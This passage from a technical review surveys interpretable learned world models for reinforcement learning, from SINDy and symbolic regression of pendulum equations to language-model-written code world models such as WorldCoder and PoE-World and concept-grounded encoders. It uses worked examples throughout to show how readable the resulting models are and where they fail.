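The first term comes from gravity and the second from damping. Dividing time into small steps turns the equation into a transition model. In a step of 0.01 seconds, θ changes by 0.01 × ω, and ω changes by 0.01 × the acceleration. The algorithm has to find the equation from recordings of θ, ω and u.

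### Picking terms from a list

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced the best-known form of sparse regression for this purpose, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy). They assumed only that a few important terms govern the motion. The method has four steps:

1. A person writes a library of candidate terms, here 1, θ, θ², sin θ, ω and u.
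2. The algorithm calculates every term at every recorded moment, and estimates the acceleration from the changes in ω.
3. Least-squares regression finds the weighted sum of terms that best matches the acceleration.
4. The algorithm deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than a threshold, and repeats the regression on the rest until nothing more drops out.

On recordings of wide swings, the coefficients might come out like this:

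| | 1 | θ | θ² | sin θ | ω | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First regression | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −9.83 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| Final, threshold 0.05 | – | – | – | −9.80 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| Final, threshold 0.2 | – | – | – | −9.80 | – | 1.00 |

The higher threshold deletes the damping term, so the predicted pendulum never comes to rest. In *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) warn of this mistake and of the opposite one, setting the threshold so low that the model keeps unneeded terms and overfits. If ω were in degrees per second, the damping coefficient would be 0.0017, and even the lower threshold would delete it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling the terms first if their magnitudes differ greatly.

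### Searching for the whole formula

Symbolic regression searches for equations of motion the same way it searches for reward formulas, except that it scores each candidate by how well it predicts the acceleration. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used open-source tool. PySR keeps several populations of formulas, and in each round it also simplifies the new ones and tunes their constants numerically. Without tuning, a formula such as −6 sin θ, which has the right structure but fits badly because its constant is wrong, might be discarded before a random change corrected the 6.

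A common score, again with a penalty for length, is:

```
score = mean squared error + λ × number of symbols
```

Lower values are better, and λ sets how much an extra symbol must improve accuracy to be worth adding. *Uncovering Singularities in Feynman Integrals via Machine Learning* (2025) explains that PySR returns several formulas of different lengths, so a person can see how much accuracy each added symbol gained.

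### A formula that fits its data and fails elsewhere

Suppose the recordings contain only swings of up to 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, and the measured accelerations are typically off by 0.05. Leaving damping and the motor aside, two formulas compete, here with λ = 0.001:

| Formula | Symbols | Mean squared error | Score | Prediction at 0.2 rad | Prediction at 2.5 rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
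| −9.8 θ | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 | −1.96 | −24.5 |
| −9.8 sin θ | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 | −1.95 | −5.9 |

The wrong formula, −9.8θ, scores better because it fits equally well and is one symbol shorter. SINDy has the same difficulty because θ and sin θ are nearly identical over small swings, so regression can hardly separate their effects. It could return 10θ − 19.8 sin θ, which fits these data about as well as −9.8θ but predicts +13 at 2.5 radians. Fitting the data more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Adding a cubic term gives −9.8θ + 1.63θ³, which is closer to the truth for small swings but has the wrong sign at 2.5 radians.

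A planner that used −9.8θ would overestimate the work needed to swing the pendulum upright by a factor of about 2.5 (48 joules per kilogram instead of 19.6). It might then classify the motor as too weak.

Someone who knows physics could reject the formula −9.8θ without any new data. Gravity cannot accelerate this pendulum by more than 9.8, but the formula exceeds that beyond 1 radian. Gravity also exerts no turning force on a pendulum balanced exactly upright, but the formula predicts an acceleration of −30.8 there. A reader with the equation can make these checks in a minute. However, −9.8θ is also the textbook approximation for small swings, so a reader may recognise it and approve it. A damping coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would break no law of physics, so reading the equation would not reveal the error.

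### What the equations save

The small-angle formula does no harm if the angles stay small. Arora, da Silva and Moss (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy*, deliberately used it for a pole balanced on a cart, where each trial ends once the pole tilts too far. They fitted the equations to a single run of 30 steps and trained a policy on them. The policy then needed only two more episodes in the real environment. For a pendulum that has to swing upright, 20 steps were enough to recover the true equations to four decimal places. The pendulum model had 10 non-zero coefficients, and learning with it was 40 times faster than with the neural model they compared it to, which had 613,036 parameters.

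One short run is not enough for harder tasks. In *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025) fit a set of SINDy models to some initial data. They then repeatedly train a neural policy on experience generated by those models, run the policy in the full environment, and refit the models with the new data. On five simulated tasks, this took 10 to 100 times fewer interactions than PPO, a standard model-free method.

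Learning equations reduced the data needed about 100-fold on a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Two methods with neural transition models failed to learn this task from similar amounts of data. Zolman and colleagues suspect that the neural models would have succeeded with much more data, so the result favours equations when data are scarce but gives little evidence about which is better when data are plentiful.

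Using fewer simulator steps matters most when each step is slow. In one task, three air jets on a wing must counter a gust. The full simulator takes about 45 seconds per step, while the learned equations take a few milliseconds. Training on the equations cut the time needed to match PPO's typical final performance from 185 hours to 14. The resulting policy reduced the peak error in lift by 20.1%, compared with 14.3% for the best PPO policy. In another task, a rotating cylinder must reduce its drag in a flowing fluid. An earlier version of the work, *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024), reports an 8.7% reduction after 4,600 interactions, compared with 8.9% for the best PPO policy after 100,000.

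None of these five environments follows a polynomial equation, so the learned models are approximations, and some early ones were badly wrong. The first model of the cart and pole put the upright balance point at the wrong angle. A policy trained only on that model would have driven the pole to the wrong place and never steadied it. An engineer could have found the misplaced balance point by setting the acceleration to zero and solving for the angle. On the cylinder, the algorithm also learned the reward as a quadratic formula, and the first version of that formula was negatively correlated with the true reward. Refitting on new data corrected both errors without anyone having to read the equations.

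After 13,000 interactions, the better half of 20 cylinder policies had beaten the best PPO policy, but the bottom quarter performed poorly despite refitting. Zolman and colleagues attribute this partly to learned equations whose predictions diverge, especially early in training. They limit the effect by restarting any run simulated with the learned equations when it leaves a set range of states.

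Other researchers have since used SINDy to control fluid flows (Wolf, Botteghi and Manzoni, 2025), and the survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) lists uses on vehicles, soft robots and a jumping quadruped. In *Learning from Less* (Dixit et al., 2025), 75 interactions with Mountain Car, a simple driving task, produced a model whose predictions had a correlation of over 0.997 with the true values. Such a high correlation doesn't prove that a model has the right equation, because on small swings even the approximation −9.8θ has a correlation of over 0.9999 with the pendulum's true acceleration.

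### A simulated arm and a real one

Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*, tested learned formulas on real hardware. They started from the standard equations for a rigid seven-joint arm and learned a correction for what those equations leave out, such as friction. The result predicts the motor torque that a given movement requires. Solved for acceleration, the same kind of equation would serve as a transition model. These are the ranges of relative error over the seven joints:

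| Form of the correction | Simulated arm, new movements | Real arm, training data | Real arm, new movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression (PySR) | 0.001–0.004 | 0.18–0.65 | 0.23–0.58 |
| SINDy | 0.001–0.004 | 0.03–0.18 | 4.1–59.4 |
| Neural network | 0.24–0.99 | 0.03–0.33 | 0.47–1.28 |

The simulated test was easy to fit with formulas because the standard equations differed from the simulator only in damping. Each correction therefore needed little more than one coefficient per joint, and both methods recovered those coefficients to within 1%.

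On the real arm, SINDy fitted the training data best but failed completely on new movement. PySR's short formulas fitted the training data worst but predicted new movement best. The test movement lasted only about a minute, on one arm, so this is weak evidence for a general ranking. SINDy is designed to produce short equations, but its formulas here were unreadable and too long to print in the paper. They were built from a library of 1,275 terms per joint, including every product of two of the 49 inputs.

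The short formulas repay reading. When PySR learned the torque without starting from the standard equations, it produced this for the first joint, with ω as the joint's speed:

```
torque = acceleration + ω × (4.72 - ω²)
```

Mower and colleagues describe terms like the second as resembling friction, and at low speeds it does. Above 2.2 radians per second, it changes sign and would push the joint along instead of slowing it. For the fifth joint, the correction to the standard equations subtracts the gravity torque that those equations include. Mower and colleagues point out this partial "undoing" and say that some of the more complex terms may be accidents of the data. A reader can see from the formula that something is wrong, but needs measurements to tell whether the error is in the standard equations or the correction.

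### Coordinates, library and noise

The choice of variables can decide whether a short equation exists at all. Li and colleagues give the example of a camera that records the pendulum's horizontal and vertical position instead of its angle. With x and y measured from the pivot, and ignoring damping and the motor, the single term −9.8 sin θ becomes two equations with three terms each:

```
horizontal acceleration =  9.8 x y - x × (horizontal speed)² - x × (vertical speed)²
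vertical acceleration   = -9.8 x²  - y × (horizontal speed)² - y × (vertical speed)²
```

These equations are just as true, but few people would recognise a pendulum in them. Li and colleagues advise converting to the natural coordinates beforehand whenever someone knows them.

Libraries also grow quickly with the number of variables. With all squares and products, 3 variables give 10 terms, and the wing task's 318 measurements and 3 jets would give 52,003. Zolman and colleagues first compress the measurements into a few dominant patterns of flow. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2019 method in which a neural network learns the compressed coordinates while sparse regression finds equations for them. Both approaches shorten the equation, but its variables become amounts of particular patterns. Unless someone can say what each pattern means physically, the equation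 is simulatable but not decomposable.

A safer way to shrink the problem is to build in what people already know. For a simulated quadcopter, Li and colleagues keep the terms from rigid-body physics fixed and use SINDy to learn only the unknown parts, such as drag and the effect of the motors. The result is also easier to check because a reader can concentrate on the learned terms.

Noise causes the largest errors when the algorithm estimates rates of change. If the pendulum's angle sensor picks up a vibration of a thousandth of a radian at 50 cycles per second, the error in the calculated acceleration reaches 99 radians per second squared, ten times the largest effect of gravity. Engineers can smooth the data first, or use "weak" versions of SINDy that avoid calculating the rate of change at each moment. Zolman and colleagues instead have the model predict the next state directly.

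They also fit many models to random subsets of the data and take the median of each coefficient. Differences between the models' predictions show the engineer where data are missing. For example, if some models of the pendulum use θ and others use sin θ, their predictions will nearly match at 0.2 radians and differ by 18.6 at 2.5 radians. But if the library doesn't include sin θ, all the models may make the same wrong prediction.

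### What a neural remainder hides

Sometimes no practical library is complete. *Discovering Unknown Inverter Governing Equations via Physics-Informed Sparse Machine Learning* (2026) deals with power converters that run their manufacturers' secret control logic, and judges an exhaustive list of terms infeasible. A common answer is to add a neural network that learns whatever the equation misses:

```
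prediction = equation + network
```

This usually improves the predictions, but it can make the equation meaningless. Suppose the equation for the pendulum is −9.8θ, and a network trained on wide swings corrects it perfectly. At 0.2 radians the correction is under 1% of the true acceleration, so the equation describes the model well. At 2.5 radians the correction is +18.6, more than three times the true acceleration, and someone who read only the equation would be misled about what the model predicts. A flexible enough network could even correct +9.8 sin θ, in which gravity points upwards, so accurate predictions from the combined model are no evidence that the equation is right.

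Designers can keep the network's correction to the equation small. In *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (2026), SINDy fits the equation first, then the equation's coefficients stay frozen while a network that starts at zero learns the remaining error. *SJEPA* (2026) trains the equation and the network together and measures how much the model relies on the network. Without a restriction, the network largely accounted for motion that the equation could have explained. A penalty on the size of the correction prevented this. A hard limit would help a reader more, because if the network can change the acceleration by at most 0.5, the equation's value is always within 0.5 of the model's prediction.

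If the network's correction is well restrained, it can also help identify the term missing from the equation. In the SJEPA experiment, the true motion included drag that grows with the square of the speed, which the equation could not express. With the penalty, the network's correction closely matched the equation's error on new data. An engineer who plotted that correction against speed would have a good chance of recognising the curve and adding drag to the library.

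## Learning dynamics as rules and programs

Equations suit quantities that change smoothly, but much of what a robot has to predict changes in jumps. For example, a box is either on the stack or on the floor, and a key opens one door but not another. Researchers write this kind of knowledge as rules or programs. Algorithms could already learn such rules in the 2000s, and since 2024 much of the new work has used language models to write the whole transition model as code.

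### Rules with weighted outcomes

Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, learned what happens when a simulated gripper picks up and puts down blocks. The blocks varied in size, piles sometimes fell over, and the gripper worked only on medium-sized blocks, and not reliably even then. Each learned rule has an action, the conditions under which it applies, and a list of outcomes with probabilities. Here is a rule of that form for a warehouse arm, with invented numbers:

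```
ACTION      pick up X
IF          X is a medium-sized box, X is on Y, the gripper is empty
THEN  0.75  the gripper holds X, and X is no longer on Y
      0.15  X is on the floor, and no longer on Y
      0.10  anything else
```

X can be any box, so the same rule works for ten boxes or ten thousand. The command names only X, and the rule finds Y by its relation to X. Anything the chosen outcome doesn't mention stays as it was. The last line covers events too rare or complicated to describe, such as a whole stack toppling. This keeps the rule short, but a safety reviewer may want to know about those events.

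The algorithm searches for rules that make the recorded outcomes likely, and penalizes complexity. Suppose the arm lifted 30 of 40 medium-sized boxes and none of 20 large ones. A single rule for all boxes would give each lift a 0.5 probability of success, and the log-likelihood of the record would be 60 × ln 0.5 = −41.6. Separate rules for the two sizes would raise it to 30 × ln 0.75 + 10 × ln 0.25 = −22.5, since the rule for large boxes predicts every failure with certainty. The improvement of 19.1 would outweigh any moderate penalty for an extra rule. If colour makes no difference to the gripper, splitting by colour would improve the log-likelihood by almost nothing, and the penalty would exceed the gain.

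The algorithm can also define new concepts. For example, it can define "height" in terms of "on" and then learn that tall stacks tend to topple. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) describes a planner that uses such rules.

One reason Pasula and colleagues give for learning the rules is that people are notoriously bad at writing such models by hand, especially at getting the numbers right.

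Object-oriented models, which Diuk, Cohen and Littman introduced in 2008, describe a state as a list of objects with properties. A door's properties might be its position, whether it is open and whether it is locked. Several of the programs below work on states in this form.

### Write, replay, repair

A language model can predict each next state itself, or it can write a program that does. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model in the second case as the author of the world model, which consists of the code and whatever executes it. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) found that running code was four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model for every prediction.

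Most of these systems share a loop:

1. The agent records some steps, each with a state, an action, the next state and the reward.
2. A language model reads a sample of them, often with a description of the task, and writes the transition and reward functions.
3. The computer runs the program on the recorded steps and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. The language model gets back examples that the program got wrong, along with any error messages, and rewrites the program. The loop continues until everything fits or the budget runs out.

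Take the warehouse cart on a dry floor. A first draft of its transition model might be:

```
def next_state(distance, battery, action):
    if action == "slow":
        return distance - 1, battery - 1
    if action == "fast":
        return distance - 2, battery - 2
    if action == "charge":
        return distance, battery + 1
```

| Distance, battery | Action | Recorded result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
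| 2, 3 | slow | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2, 3 | fast | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 3 | fast | 0, 1 | **−1, 1** |
| 2, 1 | charge | 2, 4 | **2, 2** |

The transition accuracy is 50%. The language model receives the two failures and changes two lines:

```
    if action == "fast":
        return max(distance - 2, 0), battery - 2
    if action == "charge":
        return distance, battery + 3
```

All four predictions are now right, and the loop stops. But charging really fills the battery to 4 units, and this program predicts 6 if the cart charges with 3 units left. Anyone who knows the battery's capacity could correct that line on sight. The program also lets the cart drive fast on 1 unit of charge, because no recorded step shows what happens then. That is an omission, like the missing line about people in the cart's reward function. (Programs can match every recorded step and still lose games, as the title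 of *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) suggests, and a later section takes this up.)

### Little data, and some guessing

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) tested the loop on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Using GPT-4, the agent built a working model from its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the program cost about $15, and the agent could then play without calling the language model again. The agent still couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner.

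GPT-4 solved only about 15% of basic Sokoban levels when it chose the moves itself, even though its training data certainly included text about the game. The researchers also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned this rule, which standard Sokoban lacks. In AlfWorld, a simulated household with appliances and containers, the program grew to more than 250 lines.

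Besides fitting the record, WorldCoder requires the program to be optimistic, meaning it must predict that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. This gives the agent somewhere to look for a reward it has never received, which fitting the record alone does not do. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never found the key, the language model might write a reward for touching the key. That reward may be wrong, but it leads the agent to look for the key, and the next round of repairs can correct it. In AlfWorld, the agent achieved nothing without this requirement.

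The requirement also guarantees that the agent reaches the goal within D × (K + 1) actions, if the true rules are among the programs it could write and its planner is optimal. D is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one rules out a program that the others allow. With D = 20 and K = 9, the limit is 200 actions. Each failed plan gives the agent an observation that its program could not explain, and this can happen at most K times.

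Optimism makes the code harder to audit. The reward for touching the key is a guess with no supporting evidence, but it looks the same as a line that has matched hundreds of recorded steps. Showing beside each line how many recorded steps had used it would help, much as counting the steps in each leaf exposes weak parts of a reward tree.

WorldCoder also keeps the transition and reward functions separate, so a person can change the goal without changing the rules of the world. It has no library of parts to reuse across tasks, which Tang and colleagues list as a limitation. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) addresses this with TheoryCoder-2, an agent that learns reusable abstractions and needs significantly less experience than WorldCoder.

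### Which draft to repair

As in the search for reward code, repairing only the latest draft can waste attempts on a program that won't improve. WorldCoder keeps all its drafts and picks the next one to repair at random, favouring programs that fit the data well or have had few repairs. Dainese and colleagues instead search a tree of programs, in which the language model can keep the first few lines and write a new continuation, correct a specific wrong prediction, or fix code that crashes. A crashed program would normally score zero and drop out of the search, so the method gives it a temporary score while the language model tries up to three times to fix it.

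They compared the two methods on 18 standard reinforcement learning tasks, with about ten recorded trajectories for most tasks. The return is 0 for random actions and 1 for a planner that uses the real environment as its model. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo and ten calls per task:

| Tasks | Method | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions | Tree search | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Discrete actions | WorldCoder's method | 0.87 | 0.79 |
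| Continuous actions | Tree search | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Continuous actions | WorldCoder's method | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The difference on discrete tasks was within the margin of error, but it was clearer with the weaker Llama 3 and 50 calls, where tree search raised the return from 0.60 to 0.76.

Accuracy in this table gives equal weight to the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends, so it isn't the same as transition accuracy. In a task whose episodes rarely end, a program that always predicted that the episode would continue would score nearly 0.33 even if it got everything else wrong, so 0.40 on the continuous tasks is poor. The score can also be high even when the program is wrong about what the planner needs most. Dainese and colleagues found that programs often mispredict the states that end an episode, particularly successful ones, because few recorded steps show them.

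More repairs can greatly improve a program. In a simplified game where the player must work out from a manual which item defeats which monster, ten calls to GPT-4 Turbo produced a program with an accuracy of 0.71 and a return of 0.31. With 50 calls, both reached 1.00.

### Where chance goes in the program

WorldCoder and the method of Dainese and colleagues both assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The wet floor in the cart example breaks this assumption. If the record contains two fast trips from the same state, and only one ended in a skid, no deterministic program can match both. If the trips differ in an irrelevant detail, such as battery charge, the language model could make the program fit by adding a rule that carts skid at 3 units of charge.

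*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) treats chance as an extra player, as game theorists do. After the cart drives fast on a wet floor, the program would give the next move to "chance", which plays "skid" with probability 0.2 and "no skid" with probability 0.8. Everything else stays deterministic, so the replay test still works, and a reader can see the 0.2 directly.

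However, the recorded steps include the outcomes of chance events, so the tests Lehrach and colleagues describe check what follows a skid but not how often skids happen. A program that set the probability of a skid to 0.05 instead of 0.2 would pass them all. This matters less for card and dice games, where the written rules specify the probabilities, than it would for a wet floor.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the model into many small programs, which they call experts. Each expert predicts one aspect of the next state under certain conditions, and has no effect the rest of the time. The system converts each prediction into probabilities, with a little left over for other values, raises them to the power of the expert's weight, and multiplies the results:

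```
P(next state) is proportional to  P1^w1 × P2^w2 × P3^w3 × ...
```

Suppose one expert predicts that the cart's fast trip on a wet floor will go well, and another predicts a skid. Each gives its own prediction a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1. With a weight of 1.63 for the first expert and 1 for the second, the odds of a good trip are 9^(1.63 − 1), or about 4 to 1, which gives the correct skid probability of 0.2. An algorithm fits the weights to the record and deletes experts whose weights are close to zero.

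A reader of this model would find two short programs and two weights, but would have to calculate the 0.2 probability of a skid. The result would change if a third expert also made a prediction about wet floors. The probabilities are also ambiguous, because the method deliberately uses them to cover what the programs fail to capture. A 20% chance of a skid could mean that the floor is unpredictable or that the model is crude.

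### Guessing what the agent can't see

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that a program modeling a game needs. They cover the next state, the legal actions, whose turn it is, the payoffs and what each player observes. Games with hidden information need one more function. In poker, for example, what happens next depends on cards the player can't see, so this function takes what the player has seen and returns a complete history that could have led to it.

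Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs from a game's written rules and five recorded games, with up to 500 calls for repairs. To test the history function, they ran the history it returned through the program and checked that this produced exactly what the player had seen. For example, a history that deals the opponent a card the player is holding would fail. A history that passes is possible but may be unlikely.

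They used ten games, four of them invented for the study so that the language model could not have seen any code for them. For all five games without hidden information, the programs were correct or nearly so on new games. These are results for four of the others:

| Game | Transition accuracy | Valid histories, hidden cards recorded | Valid histories, hidden cards never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
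| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 97% |
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | 10% |

Program generation failed for gin rummy even with all 500 calls, probably because the game's scoring has several stages that depend on each other. A planner using the generated programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games.

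In the last column of the table, the language model had no access to the hidden cards, even afterwards. The researchers dropped every test that needed them, so the program could use any hidden state that reproduced what the players observed. A variable called "opponent's hand" may therefore not match the opponent's actual hand, so readers can't rely on its name.

A single frame of an Atari game hides a different kind of information, such as how long ago a jump began. PoE-World's experts can use the whole history of the game, so adding a rule about falling doesn't require changes to the rules about walking. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a single program that specifies which rule takes priority when several apply, for example when the player touches both a rope and a platform. The language model is given a file describing the game's layout and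 controls, and recorded steps chosen because something unusual happened in them.

The choice of examples mattered more than repairing the programs. Dong and colleagues fitted 279 informative steps into the prompt by listing only what changed in each step. When they replaced these with 17 consecutive steps in full, the accuracy of one language model's program fell from 46% to 8%. They also tried repair but dropped it because the gains were inconsistent.

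To compare the systems, they held each action for several frames and checked whether the program predicted the player's position to the exact pixel. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game, Mind-Studio was right for 48.7% of the actions the agent chose, and PoE-World for 0.3%. The gap was smaller on states from random play (16% and 5%), and PoE-World did better in another game, Alien. The more accurate predictions didn't get the agent further in Montezuma's Revenge. With the same language model as planner, it reached five of eight subgoals whether the predictions came from Mind-Studio, PoE-World or the language model itself. Mind-Studio's program is also deterministic, so it can't represent enemies that reappear at random, and an action it predicts to be safe may be fatal in the game.

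### A hundred lines or four thousand

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World and WorldCoder a demonstration of under a minute for each of two Atari games. For Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder produced fewer than 100 lines of code, and PoE-World more than 4,000. WorldCoder's program had no rules for platforms and ladders, so the player could fly anywhere. It also let the player fire bullets, which the real game doesn't. PoE-World's program captured how platforms and ladders limit movement.

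On random frames, PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. It was the only method to collect the key in Montezuma's Revenge, which PPO failed to do even after 20 million steps. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PoE-World scored −12.3 and WorldCoder scored −17.0. PPO did much worse than both after 100,000 steps, but scored 17 after 20 million.

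Anyone who has played Montezuma's Revenge could probably find the flying and the bullets in WorldCoder's program within minutes. Reading PoE-World's program at ten lines a minute would take almost seven hours, and the reader would also have to work out how the weights resolve conflicting predictions. WorldCoder's model is worse but much easier to check. A larger program also slows the planner. Dong and colleagues could not get PoE-World's own planner to finish a game within their time limit, so they used a different planner with PoE-World's predictions in their comparison.

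A few short rules can still improve a large model. PoE-World learns hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Its planner succeeded in five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge with these constraints, and in two of nine without them. Prediction accuracy hardly changed (31% and 30%), so an engineer looking only at accuracy would not have seen that the constraints mattered. The constraints are also a good place for a reader to start, since people can often recognise an impossible scene without knowing the game's code.

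### Structure first, constants afterwards

Programs do poorly on continuous motion partly because the language model has to write both the law of motion and its constants. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, separate these tasks. They ask a language model for six programs that differ in structure, each with at most 12 named constants. An optimizer then fits the constants to recorded motion, and the system keeps the program that best predicts five steps ahead on held-out data.

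One test used a two-link arm. The state includes the arm's two joint angles and the position of its fingertip. The winning program computed the fingertip from the joints:

```
finger x = base x + length1 × cos(joint1) + length2 × cos(joint1 + joint2)
finger y = base y + length1 × sin(joint1) + length2 × sin(joint1 + joint2)
```

The language model had set both link lengths to 1, and the optimizer brought them to within 3% of the true 0.12 metres. Bai and Xiong also ran six earlier methods with three language models each. Seventeen of the resulting programs loaded, and none of them used a sine or cosine. Many moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, and no choice of constants could have repaired those programs.

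The table shows how often a planner succeeded with different models, all written by the language model that worked best for VisualPatchWorld:

| Model | Move through a door | Two-link arm | Pick and place a cube | Push a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts no change at all | 5% | 16% | 69% | 0% |
| PoE-World | 22% | 30% | 69% | 0% |
| WorldCoder | 95% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Lehrach and colleagues' method | 95% | 41% | 64% | 21% |
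| VisualPatchWorld, six proposals | 94% | 84% | 82% | 0% |
| VisualPatchWorld, revised | 94% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| True simulator | 100% | 100% | 88% | 97% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which saw fewer of the recorded steps and were mostly developed for games. But when Bai and Xiong limited VisualPatchWorld to one proposal, its result on the arm fell within the range of the older methods' results, so its advantage came from having the right structure among its six proposals. A weaker language model never proposed the joint equations, and its program did no better than one that predicts no change. It did propose them after first writing a list of 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics, which plays the same role as SINDy's library of terms.

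The revised version adds contact physics that the language model writes and debugs on simple test scenes. Solvers that pass these tests can still give the planner wrong predictions if the recordings rarely show the relevant event. In the door task, only 21 of the 892 steps touched a wall, and the fitted wall was in the wrong place. In the cube task, the recordings never showed how wide the gripper opens, and the optimizer set the grasping radius to 40 centimetres. Named constants help here because an engineer could reject that number without running anything.

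### What a person can read and change

| Design | What there is to read | A typical small edit |
|---|---|---|
| Relational rules | Conditions and outcome probabilities | Change a condition or a probability |
| WorldCoder | One program, with the reward kept separate | Rewrite a rule, or swap the goal |
| Tree search over edits | One function for state, reward and ending | Rewrite a rule |
| PoE-World | Hundreds of small programs with weights | Delete or reweight one |
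| Lehrach and colleagues' method | Functions that follow a game's written rules | Correct one rule against the text |
| VisualPatchWorld | One law and a few named constants | Change a constant or add a limit |
| Mind-Studio | One program, with an order of priority | Reorder two rules |

Lehrach and colleagues' design helps a reader most, because the written rules specify what each function should do. With the others, the reader must rely on the recorded data or their own knowledge of the world. Edits to a PoE-World model are the smallest, but their effects are the hardest to predict, since deleting one expert increases the influence of every other expert that makes predictions about the same thing.

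All the code-writing projects present readability as an advantage. Tang and colleagues call their Sokoban program "human-understandable" and say that code allows people to audit what a system knows. Dainese and colleagues describe code as interpretable, Lehrach and colleagues list verifiability as a benefit, and Bai and Xiong describe their laws as readable and editable. Their experiments measured predictions, cost and success at tasks, but not whether people could find a planted mistake or predict the effect of an edit. Dong and colleagues state that their work involved no human-subject data.

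Bai and Xiong came closest to testing editing when they edited two learned programs themselves. Two runs on the two-link arm had produced the same equations with almost the same constants, but only one program stopped the elbow at 2.77 radians, close to the simulator's real limit of 2.79. Adding that limit to the other program raised its success rate to that of the true simulator, and removing it from the first lowered its rate to 82.8%. The error on held-back data barely changed, because the arm rarely bent that far in the recordings. An engineer comparing only the programs' errors would have had no reason to prefer either, but one who read them side by side could have noticed the extra limit. Bai and Xiong's revised system searches the recordings for such limits automatically, so it doesn't rely on a person to notice them.

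## Linking readable symbols to images and sensor data

Most of the programs in the last section start from a state that already consists of symbols, such as a list of objects with their positions. A robot with a camera starts from pixels. Before it can apply a rule about lava, it has to turn those pixels into symbols such as "lava in row 3, column 5", usually with a neural network called an encoder. The link between a symbol and the sensor data it is meant to describe is called the symbol's grounding.

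Suppose a planner follows the rule "never enter lava", and the shortest route to its goal crosses a lava cell. If the encoder labels that cell as floor, the planner takes the route because every predicted state obeys the rule. Someone who checked the rule, the transition model and the plan would find nothing wrong. The cart whose moisture sensor was by the loading door had the same problem, but a person could see where that sensor was, whereas nobody can read the thousands of weights that produce an encoder's mistakes.

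### A world model with named concepts

Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, introduced Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWMs), whose states consist entirely of named symbols. Their harder test game is Two Rooms, in which the agent has to step on a button to open a door and then reach a goal in the other room without touching lava. People write the transition rules, and training changes only the encoder. The method works as follows:

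1. The encoder takes an image of the 9 × 15 grid. For every cell, it gives each of six concepts (agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door) a degree of truth from 0 to 1, or 810 numbers in all.
2. Hand-written rules in temporal logic compute the next state from these numbers and the action. For example, if the agent moves right and the next cell is free, the agent will be in that cell at the next step.
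3. During training, each recorded trajectory comes with three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent eventually reached the goal, whether it eventually stepped on lava, and whether the door eventually opened.
4. To plan, the encoder processes only the first image. The planner then adjusts a sequence of up to 40 actions until "eventually at the goal" is as true as possible in the predicted states.

Labelling every concept in every cell would take 33,210 labels for a trajectory of 41 images, whereas this method uses three. It uses fuzzy logic to compare a yes-or-no label with degrees of truth, giving "a or b" the value a + b − ab. "Eventually" is an "or" over all the steps, so if "agent on lava" has the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in three successive steps, "eventually on lava" has the value 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. The training error is then 0.07 if the label is "yes" and 2.63 if it is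 "no".

These labels don't show where the lava was, but the rules limit where it could have been. There is exactly one agent, and each predicted state has to match what the encoder finds in the next image, so "agent" has to be the thing that moves according to the actions. If the agent died on lava after moving right, then the cell to the right of its previous position was lava, and the cells it had crossed safely were not.

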